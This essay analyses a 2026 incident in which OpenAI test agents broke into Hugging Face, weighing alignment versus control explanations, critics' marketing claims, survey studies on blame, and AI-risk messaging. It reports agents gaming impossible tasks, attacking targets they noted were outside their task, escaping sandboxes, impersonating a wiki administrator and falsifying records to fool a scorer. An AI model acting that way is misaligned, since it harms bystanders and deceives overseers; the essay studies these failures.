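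In *OpenAI's rogue agents are a wake-up call*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim concluded that people do not seem to have reliable ways to curb very powerful AI systems. In July, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* had likewise treated the inability to control AI as more important than the models' hacking skill.

A milder version of the alignment reading circulated in July. The blogger ndurner, in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, relayed a distinction between misalignment about means and misalignment about ends. On this account, the models pursued only the goal OpenAI had set, a high score, but used forbidden methods to reach it. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI described an early case in 2016, in which an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles. ndurner also reported the researcher Herbie Bradley's view that the incident did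 not imply more dangerous tendencies, such as resisting correction or gathering resources for their own sake. Developers had already fixed smaller versions of the problem, in which models cheated on coding tests, and Bradley expected them to fix new ones as they appeared.

METR's report complicated this account a month later. An agent that sacrifices its own score to help other agents is acting outside its assigned task, even if the group is still trying to pass the test. But the investigators did not report agents pursuing any larger aim, so the distinction between means and ends still holds, though less strongly.

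### Neglected precautions

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In an interview quoted on the institute's website, she described the attack as a story about OpenAI "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it. She also thought talk of autonomy was convenient for OpenAI because it let the company "absolve themselves of any responsibility" and made the models look unstoppable, when in her view they had no autonomy or intent.

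Many security practitioners agreed with her about the engineering. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, by the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), collects some of their reactions. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits thought that OpenAI had failed to contain its models after switching off their safeguards. Jake Williams of IANS Research said that what one person calls an escaped model, another would call an admission that the sandbox, or closed test environment, was built wrong. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) found the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who had called the announcement mainly publicity, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI was "completely reckless" because it had reduced the guardrails, used poor sandboxes and failed to watch closely enough to intervene.

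OpenAI's August account supported most of this criticism, since it showed that the company had missed both the early warnings and the attack itself. The newsletter Interconnects blamed frantic competition for laboratories' failure to watch their models closely. The critics were less convincing about the nature of the models than about OpenAI's carelessness.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis argued in its online journal that machines have instructions, not intent. He wrote that nobody says a Tesla "went rogue" when its program misses a stop sign, and that saying this of an AI tool shifts liability away from whoever programmed it. But a car that misses a stop sign has not recognised the sign, whereas many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and then attacked it. How often agents will do this is worth knowing, whether or not it is called intent.

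Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further than Lewis. He wrote that later research had shown agents following a logical path out of a poorly restricted environment "rather than 'cheating' or 'hacking'". The path was logical, but both words are still accurate, because the agents went through another company's systems and were trying to fool a scorer. Higgins had better grounds for complaining that journalists accept AI companies' accounts of events more readily than those of other industries.

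Khlaaf's claim about OpenAI's motives is harder to test than her claim about its engineering. Critics noticed at once that the July statement played down the company's choices. But this does not show that OpenAI described the models as autonomous to escape blame, because that description was partly true. The models had chosen Hugging Face as a target without anyone suggesting it.

### The suspicion of marketing

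The strongest version of the marketing suspicion is that the attack was a stunt, or that OpenAI exaggerated it to impress investors. After Newton posted about agents leaving notes for one another, a Bluesky user told him the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he called this ridiculous, arguing that OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked one of its partners, the company had failed to notice for days, and law enforcement had become involved.

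Newton discloses at the top of his columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its leaders often warn about AI risk, so the relationship could incline him to criticise OpenAI and to take the danger seriously. But his reply to the stunt theory depends on facts that Hugging Face and Reuters reported independently.

The incident also hurt OpenAI later. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Williams strongly suspected that the cause was a control failure in OpenAI's testing laboratory, and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again if that proved true. On 12 September NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI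 would delay its initial public offering. The timing does not prove that the incident caused the delay, but the delay fits poorly with the claim that OpenAI staged or exaggerated an attack to sell shares.

Klonick defends a more careful version of the suspicion. She denies that OpenAI arranged the breach, and quotes Mowshowitz's retort that it "was not a marketing pitch you morons". She complains that the company turned a real crisis into a product demonstration. OpenAI described the models as relentless and offered the victim access to its defensive tools. Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so helps to advertise them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made the advertising easier by calling the attack "quite mind-blowing".

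A company can try to profit from a crisis and fail, so the costs that came in September do not refute Klonick. Newton partly conceded her point when he considered whether OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability. He doubted the benefit could outweigh the risk of having a model that might attack other companies. That risk is a good reason not to want such an incident, but once one has happened, a company loses little by describing it flatteringly.

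Newton also applied the word "denialism" to two other arguments. Some of his critics said that agents have no intent, so there is nothing to worry about. Others said that the models were merely imitating hacker stories in their training data. Newton answered that the victim of an attack will not much care where the attacker got the idea, and that people should worry more if science fiction in the training data can produce real attacks. These replies work against the social media users he quoted, but less well against Khlaaf, who thinks the incident was serious and wants people to be angry about something else.

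### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay of more than 13,000 words on 14 September. They were known for the view that AI is a "normal technology" that people can keep control of, like electricity or the internet. The incident was a difficult case for that view, and they disagreed with both camps.

They began by agreeing with security practitioners that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and that known methods would have prevented the attack. These methods belong to a field called AI control, which includes isolation, monitoring and restricted access. Control work tries to limit the harm an agent can do even if alignment work has failed to change what the agent pursues.

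Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the view, held by some practitioners, that companies can simply apply 30-year-old security methods to agents. They think control of more capable agents is unsolved and will stay so without investment. They want research into better methods, then practical tools built from what researchers already know, and finally changes inside companies so that staff use the tools. In July, OpenAI failed mainly at the last of these.

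They nevertheless think an extra dollar will do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They also reject the assumption, common among safety researchers, that an agent outside human control is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each. In their view, hacking is urgent because agents can carry it out on their own, and biological and military risks also need specific defences.

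They say only briefly that companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear. But they warn that deciding who is responsible does not solve the technical problem of preventing the next incident. A court could make OpenAI pay for every break-in without anyone learning how to contain a stronger agent.

Kapoor and Narayanan have long argued for a "continuity hypothesis", the idea that dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for people to notice and respond. They think recent incidents support it, because the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure.

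This is probably the weakest part of the essay, because any agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the evidence. Even a clumsy case can stay secret for months. Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They created an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing one letter with an almost identical Cyrillic one. The impersonation began on 26 May, and OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before the public heard around the start of September. Gradual progress helps only if the people who see the early signs tell others or act on them.

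Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, as opposed to when the public uses them. They said they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had underestimated how uneven AI progress is, and so how quickly models could improve in a single field such as hacking.

The second admission has the largest consequences. Their original essay, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. They could still say that steady research and organisational standards count as neither. But if companies do not take even basic precautions voluntarily, someone has to force them to, which strengthens the case for strong policy.

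The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had objected to the original essay on other grounds, disputing its claim that control is enough without alignment. The Hugging Face incident cannot settle this question, because OpenAI's controls were too poor to be a fair test of what good controls can do.

### Several necessary causes

A cause is necessary for an event if the event would not have happened without it, and many accidents have several necessary causes. A kitchen fire may depend on a hot stove, a pan of oil and a cook who has gone to answer the door. Someone who calls the absent cook "the" cause has chosen one of the three, perhaps for good reasons, but the facts of the fire don't require that choice.

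Klonick made a choice of this kind when she wrote that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". The open door was necessary but not sufficient, because the models also had to go through it. All the conditions in the table were probably necessary for an attack that large.

| Condition | How it contributed | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The agents who looked for ways to cheat were usually ones with tasks they could not solve | Whoever built or checked the test |
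| Agents willing to ignore limits | Many noted that the target was outside their task and attacked anyway | OpenAI's training teams |
| A shared service with a route to the internet | It let agents find one another and reach the outside world | OpenAI's infrastructure teams |
| No effective monitoring | Nobody at OpenAI saw the attack in time to stop it | OpenAI's managers and security staff |
| Exposed credentials and weaknesses at Hugging Face | They gave the agents a way in | Whoever exposed the credentials, and Hugging Face |

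OpenAI's technical report supports this reading. It finds that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, so a precaution the company already had might have been enough. But the report's plan of action also includes changes to how OpenAI trains its models, tighter security, monitoring of agents' reasoning and a faster response to incidents, which suggests that the company saw more than one cause. Detection would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who saw the warning signs in May did not prevent the incident in July.

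Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped the attack. Some people infer that the agents' behaviour is therefore no cause for concern, but precautions do not remove an agent's tendency to break into systems. That tendency will show wherever someone neglects the precautions, and many organisations besides OpenAI might neglect them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared every organisation that gives agents passwords and network access to the operator of a small chemical plant, whose mistakes can affect strangers. Most of those organisations have fewer security staff than OpenAI. Precautions that stop this year's agents may also fail against next year's, a point Cotra makes and Kapoor and Narayanan accept.

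Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, offered a better argument for calm. He asked readers to imagine testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking and finding that many crash dummies died. Such a test would reveal little about ordinary driving. OpenAI had likewise reduced its models' tendency to refuse dangerous hacking, so the company had deliberately allowed some of their willingness to attack. The analogy fails in one respect, because crash dummies stay on the test track, whereas these agents attacked a bystander. Lowered refusals might explain why an agent was willing to hack, but they do not obviously explain why it chose a target that it had just described in its notes as outside its task.

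The opposite inference, that the agents' alarming behavior excuses the company, has even less support. Surprise can be an excuse when nobody could have expected what happened, but OpenAI had already seen similar incidents. An employee told Booth that the attack looked like a warning shot to people outside the company, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside it. Kyle Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, used these remarks to argue that the attack was not a one-time slip. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure on 20 July that one of its models had found a flaw in its sandbox in about an hour and used it to propose a change to a public software project. A company whose models have already escaped needs stronger safeguards than other companies do.

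Another reason to reject the excuse is that OpenAI could have changed almost every condition in the table, including the agents' willingness to ignore limits, since it trained them. Blaming the agents therefore also implicates the company. But some conditions were easier to change than others. Monitoring was available, whereas Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in a remark quoted by Platformer that "No lab has a robust solution" to the industry's problems with its models. The lack of monitoring is therefore stronger evidence of negligence than the imperfect training, and OpenAI's decision to run such models without monitoring when it knew their training was imperfect is even stronger evidence.

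Many participants in the dispute accept at least part of both framings. Mowshowitz was frightened by the agents and also criticised OpenAI's August report for its lack of reflection on decision making and safety culture. Newton wrote that laboratories are responsible for their models but do not fully control them, and he thought the attack demonstrated "both things at the same time". *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* expressed a new fear of AI and accused OpenAI of stonewalling. Moody treated the incidents as serious but dismissed the word "rogue" because it misleadingly humanises software.

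### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most useful test is whether similar behaviour recurs under good precautions. It helps to count attempts separately from successes, because attempts are evidence about the agents and successes about the safeguards. If well-guarded agents keep trying to get out and sometimes succeed, Cotra's fear gains support. If they keep trying but monitors reliably catch them, Kapoor and Narayanan will look right about control. If attempts become rare as developers improve their training, Bradley's optimism will be justified.

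The evidence so far concerns attempts more than successes. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's test systems to find answers to an impossible benchmark. Keith Porcaro cited the case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), a week after OpenAI's admission. According to Platformer, the institute also found that every model in a study of hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. These results make it hard to argue that the behaviour was unique to OpenAI. They are weaker evidence about whether models would break into strangers' computers, since cheating on a test can be much less serious.

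Other real break-ins are of limited help in settling the dispute. As ndurner noted, Anthropic's own models broke in during tests that the company ran without its usual safeguards and monitoring. These cases show that the problem recurs when precautions are poor, which both camps already believed.

Researchers could give the same agents solvable tasks, or restore the safeguards that OpenAI had removed, and see whether the attempts stop. If they do, the practical lesson will be mostly about how companies design tests, as Hanania's argument suggests. If agents with solvable tasks and ordinary safeguards still attack outsiders, it will be hard to blame the test's design.

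Concealment would be another important sign. Before the incident, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which includes a scale for judging that risk. Level 2 covers isolated incidents, Level 3 covers repeated ones with a consistent pattern across different uses, and the criteria for Level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August 2026, the institute placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2, almost three weeks before METR described the falsified records. Whether those records count as strategic concealment depends on how much it matters that the agents were trying to fool a program. An agent that falsified its records to keep human staff from stopping it would be a much clearer case.

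These experiments would reveal little about OpenAI's motives. To learn those, investigators would need drafts of the July statement and messages among the people who wrote it. The company's record of disclosure is ambiguous. Saunders gave it credit for publishing the earlier escapes on 20 July without being forced to. But by OpenAI's own timeline, that was also the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. Internal messages could show whether OpenAI had planned the disclosure before it knew about the attack.

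## Whom readers blame when an AI is described as acting by itself

Heidy Khlaaf and other critics of OpenAI argued that talk of rogue or autonomous models takes blame off the company. Researchers can test this claim because it is about how readers react, whatever OpenAI intended. They mostly use survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. Five studies published between 2024 and 2026 are relevant to the claim, and they support it less than the critics might expect.

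A story in which "the AI did it" can differ from other stories in its wording or in its facts. When the invented freight company's agent got into a customer's payment system, a reporter could write "the agent took £40,000" or "the company took £40,000 using an agent" about the same event. If a manager had told the agent to use the customer's password, the event itself would be different, and readers who then blamed the manager more would be responding to what happened, not to how the reporter described it. Some researchers have varied the wording of the same facts, and others have varied the AI's autonomy, meaning how much it decided for itself.

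"Rogue" headlines usually make the AI the grammatical subject and suggest that it acted on its own. In the headline of Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026), the agent is the subject of "hacks," and "rogue" implies that nobody told it to hack anyone.

### The same facts in different grammar

Grammar can affect how much readers blame someone, even in stories without AI. In a 2011 experiment by psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people read a story in which a Mrs Smith reaches for a napkin and a tablecloth catches fire. Those who read that "she toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than those who read that "the candle toppled".

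A sentence with an AI as its subject might work in a similar way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb presents ChatGPT as an agent and can encourage readers to picture a speaker with intentions. The researchers doubt that grammar alone can make people see a mind in a machine, but think it may strengthen the tendency.

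*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), a short report from the University of South Carolina, tested whether describing an AI as acting by itself protects the company that made it from blame. The researchers wrote two versions of a short story about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. and its maker, Health A.I. In both, the chatbot recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, and several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrumental version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

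The versions differ in more than grammar, since only the agentive one contains the word "error" and only the instrumental one mentions "the company's data". Both end with the victims' families preparing to sue Health A.I., which may have led participants in both groups to think about the company.

The researchers analysed answers from 122 students, who had each read one version and rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. The students gave the company the highest average rating, 70.6, compared with 49.5 for the AI and 42.4 for the patients.

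The researchers reported that agentive wording lowered the company's responsibility, with a p-value of 0.036, meaning that if wording had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that strong about 4 percent of the time. But students who read the agentive version gave the company a higher average responsibility rating (72.1) than those who read the instrumental version (69.3). The medians were 72 and 71. The answers varied so much that chance alone would often produce gaps this large, so the averages suggest that wording made little or no difference.

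Both results can be true because the researchers' regression measured something other than the difference in average ratings. It used only the order of the ratings, since many students had chosen 0, 50 or 100. More importantly, it let the effect of wording vary with students' self-reported experience with AI. In such a regression, the "main effect" of wording is usually its effect at one particular level of experience, not its average effect on all students. Wording can then have opposite effects on different students and leave the average almost unchanged. In an invented example, if agentive wording raised the company's rating by 8 points among three-quarters of the students and lowered it by 12 among the rest, the average would rise by 3.

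The coefficients for wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs (z = −2.01 and z = 2.42), so the effect should shrink and then reverse as experience grows. The report instead describes the effect as stronger among experienced students. All the published figures, including the averages, would fit if agentive wording led the many students with little experience to hold the company more responsible and the few with a lot to hold it less responsible. If that is right, the wording protected the company only among people who felt they knew AI well, while worries about headlines are mostly about other readers.

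The result is fragile however it is interpreted. The median student rated their own experience at 10 out of 100, so an effect among experienced people depends on a few students' answers. The researchers chose their regression from several candidates by how well each fit the data. They also checked whether the effect had stabilized as the sample grew, but only for the AI's responsibility, not the company's. The study used one story and students from one university, which is too little to establish how the public reads the news.

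In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, analysing answers from 815 Americans recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online research. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading several pages of excerpts from published articles. Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest videos and products. Half of the participants in these four groups read versions with human-like language, which said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

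To measure blame, Hou and colleagues described small and large harms and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible. In one example, a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives at a closed restaurant.

An ordinary significance test cannot show that wording has no effect, because a failure to find an effect may only mean that the sample was too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses:

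Bayes factor for no effect = P(data, if there is no effect) ÷ P(data, if there is an effect)

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. That result is about eight times as likely with a fair coin as with a coin whose bias could equally well be anything, so the Bayes factor is about 8 in favour of a fair coin. With 60 heads the factor is about 1.1, which is almost no evidence either way. Researchers usually count a factor above 3 as moderate evidence. The factor depends partly on how large an effect one expects if there is one, but Hou and colleagues got broadly similar results with narrower and wider expectations.

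In the combined results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 outcomes, including the responsibility of developers, users and the AI. It was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence still favoured no effect on developers' responsibility, but it was inconclusive on the responsibility of the AI and the user, and on fears of losing control.

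This is good evidence that reading a few pages that describe AI in human terms does not make people generally more inclined to excuse developers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a sentence such as "the model hacked a company", because the articles explained how AI works, and participants then judged harms from unrelated stories. Hou and colleagues also caution that small effects could build up if people encounter such language every day.

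Their fifth group, of 97 people, read a "Doomsday" text that was closer to the catastrophe framing. It consisted of unedited excerpts about severe dangers from AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37 in favour of a change. But they ranked developers' responsibility much as before, with a factor of 3.3 in favour of no change. Oddly, it was unclear whether the text had made them more afraid of losing control.

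So a frightening text can make people view AI more negatively without changing whom they hold responsible. The evidence on responsibility is barely moderate, and Hou and colleagues compared these readers with their own earlier answers, not with a control group. A ranking can also miss a change, because someone who came to blame the developer and the AI more, by the same amount, would still rank them in the same order.

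### When the AI chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what the AI decided. In their basic vignette, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Fifty participants rated how much they blamed the AI and Brown on separate scales from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 78.4 and Brown 45. Their explanations most often mentioned intent or foresight (26 percent of responses), followed by autonomy (20 percent) and norm-breaking (18 percent).

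In a second experiment, with about 160 people, one group read that Brown had explicitly ordered the AI to break into the bank. They blamed Brown far more than the AI, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Another group read a version that resembles the catastrophe framing, in which Brown only tells the AI about his political ambitions, and the AI then develops a drive for power and robs the bank to increase its own influence. Participants did not blame this AI measurably more than the one that had found a criminal way to carry out Brown's request.

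Participants in these experiments could rate only Brown and the AI. In a fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer and gave it a lapse of its own. The table shows the average blame for each party in the second and fourth experiments.

| What happens in the story | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 47.4 | 86.7 | Not rated |
| AI chooses the hack to meet the user's request | 73.7 | 49.7 | Not rated |
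| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 73.2 | 49.4 | Not rated |
| User orders the hack, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 49.2 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| AI chooses the hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 68.5 | 36.4 | 82.2 |

When the AI chose the hack, participants blamed the developer most, about 14 points more than the AI. The developer's blame score was also slightly higher than in the story where the user ordered the crime, though that difference could be due to chance. These results suggest that people do not excuse a developer because its AI acted by itself.

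Adding the developer to the scenario reduced the user's blame from 49.7 to 36.4, even though in the new version the user also goes grocery shopping while the AI works unsupervised. The AI's blame barely changed. Participants blamed both the AI and the developer heavily, which they could do because each party had its own scale.

The two developer stories differ in the developer's lapse as well as in the AI's decision, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of autonomy. In one, the developer knows of the danger but releases the system anyway to beat its competitors, while in the other, where the AI chooses the hack, the developer never tests the system properly. The stories also leave no doubt about the lapse. In the second, an investigation has established that testing was inadequate, and experts think better testing could have anticipated the failure. Carro and Lagnado did not test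 a story that mentions the developer but omits its lapse, though such a story would be closer to what readers get from a headline.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) offers one explanation for why people readily look past the AI. It proposes that people see an AI as constrained by its role in a team, so they hold the humans around it more responsible. Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments fits this theory. They swapped the roles, so that an AI asked Brown to make money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown's blame rating was 93.9, compared with 73.7 for the AI when it had made the same decision. The theory would also give some support to critics of the word "rogue", which suggests an AI that has escaped its constraints.

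Carro and Lagnado also found that blame depends on the number of parties in a story. When they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, participants' blame of the user for an innocent request fell to 28.2. They had not told them to treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. The experiment's story did not include a developer, so it is unclear whether a company would also be blamed less in a story with many artificial culprits, such as the 700 agents in METR's report.

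### Blame as a fixed sum

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) examined what happens when people see a mind in an AI, and it shows how much the results can depend on how the question is asked. The data come from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when few participants would have had a fluent conversation with a machine.

In one of Joo's experiments, some participants read about an unfair decision by an AI called Tay, described as a tall man of 30 who liked coffee and had a dog. Others read about the same decision by a nameless program. In one version, the decision put high-status people first for Covid vaccines. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI more than those who read about the nameless program did, but they did not blame the company, the programmers or the government significantly less.

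In another experiment, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and participants divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI and several human parties. Giving the AI a name and a personality now raised its share and lowered the company's. Because the total was fixed, someone had to lose blame when the AI gained it, but the programmer did not. Joo suggests that people find it easier to separate a company from an AI's actions because the company's role is vaguer.

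The evidence for this shift is weak. Both differences were only just significant in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant in the more usual two-tailed test. The company also received a larger share of the blame than the AI throughout. Joo's experiments give some support to the idea that the AI serves as a scapegoat, but mainly when people have to divide a fixed amount of blame.

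Unlike newspaper readers, American juries often have to divide fault into percentages, and an AI cannot be one of the parties. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the fault people would have given to an AI. They recruited 199 American graduates from Prolific as mock jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases of unintended harm.

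One of the cases is close to an agent incident. A restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server and asks it to fix his slow website. He doesn't mention that his neighbour's electronics shop uses the same server. The AI finds that the server is full, wrongly assumes that old order data is useless and deletes it without asking. The neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, loses $100,000.

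Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

About 36 percent of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case, and about a quarter of the usable first-round answers (97 of 389) did so. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the cases, with correlations of about 0.1. This suggests that most of the jurors who blamed the AI had other reasons for doing so. It does not contradict Joo, who changed how people saw the particular AI in the story.

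The jurors' explanations show how differently people can understand an AI's independence. In the deleted-data case, one juror gave the AI 65 percent of the blame because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and put no "separate blame" on the company. OpenAI's critics fear this reaction. Another juror gave the AI 35 percent and reasoned that it could delete the files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it".

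Three jurors who judged a case about a leaked manuscript gave identical answers in the first round. They show what could happen in the second.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

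Juror A moved all the AI's fault to the company, much as an employer answers for an employee. Juror B raised every remaining share in proportion. Removing the AI's 15 percent multiplies each share by 100/85, so the company's rises from 40 to 47 percent. Juror C reduced the company's share and put much more of the fault on the victim and the user.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. How common it was depends on where one thinks that blame should have gone. If the company should take all of it, as Juror A decided, there was leakage in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. The blame went only to the victim in 23 of these, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. If it is fair for the other parties' blame to increase proportionally, there was leakage in 26 of the 95 answers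 for which the calculation is possible, or 27 percent.

The lower figure better shows whether the AI shielded the company. The higher one includes people like Juror B, who favoured the company only by declining to hold it solely responsible for the AI. On the proportional measure, leakage affected only about 7 percent of all usable answers, because most did not blame the AI at all. It would still matter a great deal to a victim whose compensation it reduced.

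Every group in the study had been given the option of blaming the AI by the time it divided the fault. The survey also reminded jurors of their first answers, which may have kept their second answers close to the first. It is therefore hard to know how much fault people would have assigned to the company if they had never thought of blaming the AI.

In the final round, jurors learned rules under which a small change in someone's share of fault could greatly change who had to pay. They seldom used the rules to direct money to the victim. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed one of the rules' thresholds, and one of those moved against the victim.

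### From vignettes to "rogue" headlines

The studies suggest that making the AI the subject of a sentence does little by itself to protect a company from blame. Whether readers believe the AI chose the harmful act matters more. Readers who believe this blame the AI more, but they still blame the company heavily if they also know it was careless. OpenAI's critics therefore probably had a stronger case when they objected to what the company left out of its July statement than when they objected to the word "rogue". Readers who saw only a headline about rogue models did not learn that OpenAI had switched off safeguards.

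We don't yet know what such a reader assumes about the company. Some people may take "rogue" to mean that nobody could have prevented the attack, while others may distrust technology companies enough to assume that this one was careless. In one of Carro and Lagnado's vignettes, a "rogue AI system" tells a man to hack a bank, but they didn't compare it with a version that only left out the word "rogue".

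In the vignettes, the user and the developer are separate, and the user often gains or loses the most blame when another party enters. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both user and developer, so there was no outside user to share the blame. The other obvious human party was Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. If blame shifts between parties in real cases as it did among the mock jurors, some of it could fall on Hugging Face.

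People also read vignettes under unusual conditions. An investigation has usually settled the facts before the story begins, the companies are fictional, and participants have to show that they understood the text. Hou and colleagues dropped 85 of their 900 responses for low scores on a reading test. News readers may see a headline for a second, already have an opinion of OpenAI, and never see later reports about the company's conduct. Joo acknowledges that people may react differently to a real event than to a vignette.

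A more direct test would use a news story about a real company and independently vary whether the headline contains "rogue" and whether the text mentions the disabled safeguards. If readers blamed the company less after seeing the word, but only when the safeguards went unmentioned, reporters could fix the problem by mentioning that they were disabled. If the word reduced blame even among readers who knew this, the critics would have good reason to want reporters to drop it.

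## Which messages about AI danger change opinion

Readers can blame OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face without worrying much about AI, wanting a new law or signing a petition. Campaigners care most about those last three responses, and both they and academic researchers have tested which descriptions of AI's dangers produce them. Most of the tests compare messages about extinction with messages about harms that people can already see, and few of the messages accuse a company of anything.

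### Worry, salience, support and action

Saying that a message "works" can mean at least four things. The message may increase worry, meaning how likely or serious people say a danger is when asked. It may increase salience, meaning how high they rank AI among the problems they care about. It may win support for a policy, such as compulsory safety tests, or make people willing to act, for instance by writing to a politician.

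Someone may come to believe that AI could kill everyone and still vote on rents and hospital waiting times. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe a gap of this kind in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. About as many were worried about jobs in a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work. Yet people in the same survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

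Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in American focus groups in July backed six proposed AI measures whether or not they feared catastrophic risks.

### The distraction hypothesis

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* and other critics argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

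In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

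The table shows how much these ratings of worry differed between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. The last column adjusts for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
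|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability of causing existential harm | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
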